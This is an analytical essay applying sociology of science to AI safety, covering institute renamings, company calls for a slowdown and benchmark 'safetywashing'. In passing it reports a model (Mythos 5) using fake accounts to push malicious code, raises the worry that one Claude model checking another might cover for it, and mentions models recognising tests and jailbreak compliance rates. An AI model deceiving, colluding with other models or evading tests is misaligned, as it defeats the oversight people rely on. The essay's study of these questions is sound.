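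In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins concluded that no computer would master human language until it was embedded in human society. One of his long-standing tests used deliberate mistakes. If a writer says in a sentence that they will misspell "weird", a human editor leaves the error in, but the spell-checkers of the time corrected it.

Language models have made this part of his position out of date. They handle such sentences easily, and they became fluent mainly by training on text. Collins largely accepted this in a 2024 article, "Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge", where he called the improvement startling. He still objects that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up. Children learn right and wrong from the people who raise them, before they learn much else, whereas a language model gets its morals afterwards, from a company. Collins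 thinks this explains why models produced fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future machines might acquire something like an upbringing.

Collins's 2010 claim that people and instruments are unequal even in accepting a reading also needs revising. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, a first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Collins could reply that Claude only sorted the material and that people decided what counted as an incident. That is true of the few cases that reached people, but Claude's acceptance was probably final for the millions it passed over.

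The rest of Collins's argument is still useful. METR found that on an open-ended research task Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Knowing what matters to other researchers is the sort of thing Collins says people learn from one another. But human beginners make the same mistake, and if later models stop making it, he will have to narrow his claim again. His point about morals bears more directly on safety, since it gives a reason not to assume that training a model to be polite has given it a conscience. METR also put little weight on alignment training, though its reasons were about evidence. Neither Collins nor METR shows that the training failed. A machine can harm a human community without belonging to it, so if Collins is right about what models lack, they may be less trustworthy as witnesses but no less dangerous.

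### Dividing judgement between people and machines

In *Reassembling Agency*, Francis Lee (2025) proposes that sociologists study how scientists themselves debate and arrange the division of judgement between humans and machines. Lee calls this work by the scientists "agencing". He avoids asking what machines lack and, like Latour, denies that ANT treats all actors as alike.

Lee draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in the biosciences to describe contrasting ways of doing this. In the "concentrated" style, researchers study a few specimens in great detail. One group amputates animals' limbs and photographs the regrowth every day for weeks. Such researchers trust human judgement and fear that algorithms will manipulate the data too much. In the "panoramic" style, a laboratory has too many samples for anyone to know individually, so its staff rely on algorithms to separate data from noise.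 These algorithms often come from other laboratories, and using them means accepting the choices their makers built into them.

The distinction between panoramic and concentrated methods fits AI safety work well. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. It first used a panoramic method, having the model Claude Sonnet 5 scan all the human messages. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the system. Staff then used the concentrated method, reading the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

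Lee concludes that AI in science continues a statistical practice going back to the 1700s. That is plausible for the laboratories he studied, where the algorithm is a tool and the specimen is an animal or a blood sample. It is less convincing where one Claude model checks the conduct of another, because the checker could be suspected of covering for the other model. That suspicion doesn't arise with a DNA sequencer, even a badly calibrated one.

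Someone using his approach would also record Anthropic's division of labour without judging whether it was a good one. Reading 62 transcripts shows how often Sonnet 5 raised a false alarm, but not how many harmful conversations it missed. To estimate that, someone who knew enough biology to recognise a dangerous conversation would have to read a random sample of those it had passed as safe.

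## Using the theory to evaluate AI safety strategy

The AI safety field can test models, but it needs allies in government and industry to act on the results. In 2025 and 2026, Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of the names of the institutes they had founded to test advanced AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Some observers thought powerful allies had corrupted the field's agenda, while others thought the field was getting what it wanted.

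Nobody seems to have published an actor-network study of how the AI safety field wins allies, so the descriptions of the two cases below are new. They apply Callon's vocabulary to public documents, and a sociologist who interviewed the people involved might describe the cases differently.

### What sociologists have studied so far

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in *Thesis Eleven*, comes closest, but it applies ANT to chatbots, not to the people who worry about them. It redefines power-seeking, which writers on existential risk fear in advanced AI, so that it doesn't require a mind. Under this definition, a chatbot seeks power if its present activity tends towards greater influence over others later. The article treats the fear of an AI takeover as an echo of old stories about the supernatural. Part of its case is that language models are poorly suited to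 open mathematical questions without human help, but within months AI systems had solved several famous ones. The credentials dilemma applies here too, because the analysts accepted a verdict on a machine while experts still disagreed about it.

Others have used related theories. Galanos's lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* starts from an approach that studies how social groups settle what a technology means. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the field's internal culture in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

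Ahmed and colleagues look at four places where this happens: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what people write there, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The community teaches people what counts as a good argument while recruiting them. It also survived losing a major funder, the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022.

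They are partly right to say that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. Suppose 50 forecasters agree about a risk, but they learned to forecast on the same forums, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of 50/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about two, independent forecasters. Sociologists are well placed to discover that sort of dependence. But the dependence doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low, and beliefs learned in a close community can be true, as many of those medical students learn are.

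The study has had few replies. When somebody posted its abstract on LessWrong, one of the forums it describes, the comments were about how hard it was to read. A more substantial response is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which praises the description but points out that it sets no minimum standard for research. Ahmed and colleagues never set out to provide one, though anyone judging the field needs it. The 2026 paper proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly and let outsiders verify their claims, but somebody outside the community would still have to do the checking.

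Too few outsiders may be looking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as research traditions that share terms but differ in motivation and scope. Ethics researchers have mostly studied harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, and these were the harms the British government was willing to leave out.

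### From safety to security

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, described it as the first state-backed body to work on advanced AI safety in the public interest, according to SC Magazine UK. On 14 February 2025 her successor, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work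 "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle described the risks more broadly, telling Parliament that they may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute has acted on the risks from models. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend, and in 2026 it ran the test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code.

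The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, and also told the centre to oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology. It kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and its interest in cyber and biological risks. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for the American models used for comparison. The centre also found security flaws in an OpenAI product, which the company then fixed.

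Callon's vocabulary fits the British case easily. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the government could not achieve the prosperity it was planning for unless it could mitigate the risks of AI. That is a problematisation, because it makes the institute's work a point that ministers who care only about growth have to pass through. The new name then signals to police and defence officials that the institute's work is also theirs. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, had described AI safety as a "boundary object", a term Star helped to coin for something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. Five months before the renaming, Wang identified national security as the area where different ideas of safety were meeting.

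Critics of the UK AI Safety Institute's renaming thought something had been lost. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the defence partnership as a move towards using advanced AI in the military and national security, where AI Now thinks such systems are themselves a danger. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* saw the government putting national security ahead of broader social harms. The definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) would support these critics, since it counts any work that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. The paper also notes that a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate, so a narrower name may have lasting effects.

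However, the institute kept its work on misalignment and gained partners who know things about weapons and crime that outside researchers can't easily learn. It may also have had little work on bias to lose. Early in 2024 it did draw attention to research showing racial bias in an image generator. But the previous November, a writer at Crooked Timber (2023) had complained that the idea of safety behind Britain's AI summit ignored people denied benefits or asylum by faulty systems. If the writer was right, the renaming mostly made official an exclusion that already existed.

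The institute's staff records could settle part of this by showing how many people worked on misalignment, bias and crime before and after February 2025. Whether a body set up for the gravest risks should work on wrongly refused benefits is a question about values, which those records can't settle. In the American case, a good test would be whether the centre ever publishes as damaging a finding about an American model as it did about DeepSeek.

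### Company heads who ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Amodei's essay argued for slower development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November Amodei described the legislation he had in mind. It included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

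David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejected the idea from the start. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the companies could slow down by themselves and should ask for nothing in return. He wanted to discipline the industry through product liability, which lets injured people sue, rather than through official approvals. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that the fears were "becoming a panic". In December 2026 Axios reported that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

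An actor-network analyst could say either that the field enrolled the companies or that the companies enrolled the field. In support of the first account, the field had argued for years that competition between companies makes AI more dangerous, and Amodei now said so too. Officials had come round earlier. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how a warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, came to be included in a speech to the European Parliament, and how the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came to chair a European Commission working group. In support of the second account, the companies defined the government's problem as one of pace and proposed tests to solve it, which nobody can run without access to the companies' models. During this process, the goal changed from the pause that many of the field's members had asked for in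 2023 to a slower race.

Some people who disagree with Sacks about whether to regulate AI share his suspicion and don't think Anthropic and OpenAI should write the rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had boasted of a $30 trillion market; a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

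One can accept the more favourable reading without trusting the companies' motives. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont publicly supported international limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It was a leading maker of those gases and expected to profit from substitutes. The limits helped both DuPont and the ozone layer. The slowdown could likewise help the companies that proposed it and also reduce the risk.

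Sacks's advice to slow down unilaterally is a poor test of sincerity. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would prefer rules that bind everybody, but so would a company that was truly frightened, because its rivals could overtake it if it stopped alone. The details of the plan are more informative. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would protect large companies, because that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and half of revenue for one with $100 million. A waiting period that applied only to much stronger models would fall mainly on the leaders. Another useful sign would be whether the companies keep supporting a bill after legislators have exempted small rivals and kept company staff off the body that sets the limits.

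Even a well-designed law wouldn't satisfy everyone. Karpf's main question is who should set the pace. Someone who thinks only elected governments may do so will object to rules written by company heads, no matter how many accidents those rules prevent.

### Three standards from outside the theory

Selznick, Lakatos and a comparison of expected harm each add something that ANT leaves out, and the British renaming is a good case for testing them.

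The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the American sociologist Philip Selznick described how the agency dealt with local opposition by co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. The opposition weakened, but the colleges' allies then gained influence inside the agency. The Authority gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around the reservoirs, and it sided with these allies against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

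In what Selznick called formal co-optation, outsiders get a visible role, such as seats on a committee, but little power. In informal co-optation, they get real influence, often without any public sign of it. The partnerships Kyle announced are visible, so they are weak evidence about whether partners have informal influence. Better evidence would be an unannounced change that suited a partner, such as a decision not to test military systems.

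The exclusion of bias is weak evidence that the defence ministry co-opted the institute, because the ministry had no obvious reason to want bias excluded. An effort to please Washington would explain the exclusion better, since the new administration was hostile to work on bias, but no public document shows that this was the reason. The institute also depends on AI companies for voluntary access to their models. Its finding about Mythos 5 embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence that Anthropic had not co-opted it.

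Selznick's approach adds a baseline, the organisation's own commitments, and the analyst looks for the point at which allies begin to make the organisation's decisions. The approach can't show that every such change is a loss. The Authority's choice of allies looks like a betrayal only to someone who thinks poor farmers deserved its help.

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes and offered a standard for judging them. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members don't give up and a protective belt of hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results. For instance, the return of Halley's comet roughly when Newtonian physicists had predicted greatly strengthened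 their programme.

The institute's hard core might be that advanced models can develop dangerous abilities or aims, and that independent tests can reveal them in time. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months. If so, models should progress from one-hour tasks to nearly three-hour tasks in a year, which anybody can check. The programme would be degenerating if its researchers explained every clean test by saying the model must have recognised that it was being tested, but never predicted how the model would behave once they removed the clues.

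The new name doesn't change this hard core, so by Lakatos's standard the renaming matters only if it affects the institute's predictions or its ability to publish them. The security partnerships could limit what it publishes, and outsiders can't credit the institute with a prediction they never saw. Like Latour's test of articulation, the standard favours research that could have turned out badly for the researcher. But it is hard to use when an official or a funder needs it. Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard therefore never gives anyone a reason to abandon one. The standard also leaves out people outside the research, so an institute could meet it by predicting cyber-attacks well while ignoring the people harmed by biased systems.

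The costs of translation can be included by comparing the harm expected with the alliance to the harm expected without it. This combines the third and fourth of the four baselines for an agenda. Suppose that under its old name the institute prevents 10 units of harm a year from severe risks and 4 from bias, but has a probability *s* of keeping its funding. Under the new name it is certain to survive and prevents the same 10 units from severe risks, but does nothing about bias. The old name then prevents 14*s* units on average and the new one 10, so renaming is better if *s* is below 10/14, or about 71%. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which assumptions people might disagree about.

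| Assumption changed | The renaming prevents more harm if *s* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| The old institute's work on bias prevented only 0.5 units | 95% |
| The new partners divert effort, leaving 8 units from severe risks | 57% |
| Harm from bias counts three times as much | 45% |

The institute's records might help to establish the facts behind the second and third rows, but the last row depends on values. The probability *s* is harder to estimate. The American institute is some evidence that the danger was real, although it faced a different government. The comparison also treats all harm as something we can add up. Someone who thinks the state owes fair treatment to everyone it makes decisions about may not accept that preventing cyber-attacks makes up for treating some people unfairly.

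### A measurement of safetywashing

AI safety researchers can also present ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names this practice and suggests three ways it comes about. People tend to count research as safety work if a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their projects in terms that grant-makers like. An ANT researcher could have written that list. But Ren and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, also set a test that a benchmark could fail, which an actor-network study would not do.

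They collected scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning for 26 chat models and, separately, for 27 base models (models without the extra training that turns them into assistants). They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They used this combination as each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, reversed where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

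A Spearman correlation is 100% if two rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. For *n* models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A safety benchmark with that correlation ranks the models in nearly the same order as a capability test would.

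| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ Ambiguous) | −37.3% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
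| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. In the bottom rows of the table, by contrast, the more capable models tended to be less safe.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with the chat models' accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term, which shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A company could therefore report better "calibration" just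 by training a more accurate model.

A benchmark can measure something important even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give patients fewer false answers about medicines, the patients are safer. But Ren and colleagues show that such scores would probably have improved without safety research, so they are poor evidence that the research worked. Their advice to concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve rests on a view about what the field is for, which is easy to dispute because they state it openly. A low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either, as they warn, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability.

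The models in the study included Llama-3 and Mixtral, so its figures are dated, and later researchers have asked whether the benchmarks measure what they are named for. In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems of this kind. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.71 when the researchers used balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records), but at only 0.16 when they used the success rate on safe records alone.

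About 53% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. The correlation between scores on R-Judge and on a benchmark of harmful tasks was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. This is a reason for some caution about the exact figures that Ren and colleagues obtained from 26 models.

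In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently, so there may be no single quantity called safety for an ally to increase or reduce. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a similar correlation, 76.8%, for a closely related score.

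Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. If so, when the British institute stops looking at bias, it leaves the public with a score that mostly measures how well the model reasons. That strengthens the case for calling the exclusion a loss, provided the institute would otherwise have tested for bias.

### Dividing the work

An ANT study is worth commissioning for questions about who did what to whom, and the answers can change how much we trust the other evidence. Technical researchers have to find out what the models and tests do. Some other questions would remain open even if everyone agreed on the findings of both.

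| Subject | For an ANT study | For technical evidence | For an openly stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| British renaming | Who proposed the name, who had no say, and who sets priorities now | Whether the institute's tests detect dangerous abilities and aims | How much everyday discrimination matters beside rare catastrophes |
| American renaming | Which findings the centre held back, and at whose request | Whether American models pass the tests that DeepSeek's failed | Whether a testing body should also promote its country's industry |
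| Slowdown | Who drafted the plan and which earlier demands disappeared | Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough to find serious problems | Who may set the pace |
| Safety benchmarks | How a benchmark became standard and whom it helped | Whether scores improve when capability stays the same | Whether the field should leave alone what companies would fix anyway |

A funder should write down what it values before the results come in. Otherwise it can approve of any result by adjusting its values afterwards, for example by deciding that bias never mattered once it learns that the British institute has dropped bias from its agenda. The funder could say beforehand that the institute must keep at least a third of its staff on misalignment and publish its results even when they embarrass its partners. An ANT study could then show how the institute decides which projects count as misalignment research,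 since a team under pressure to meet the target might relabel its work.
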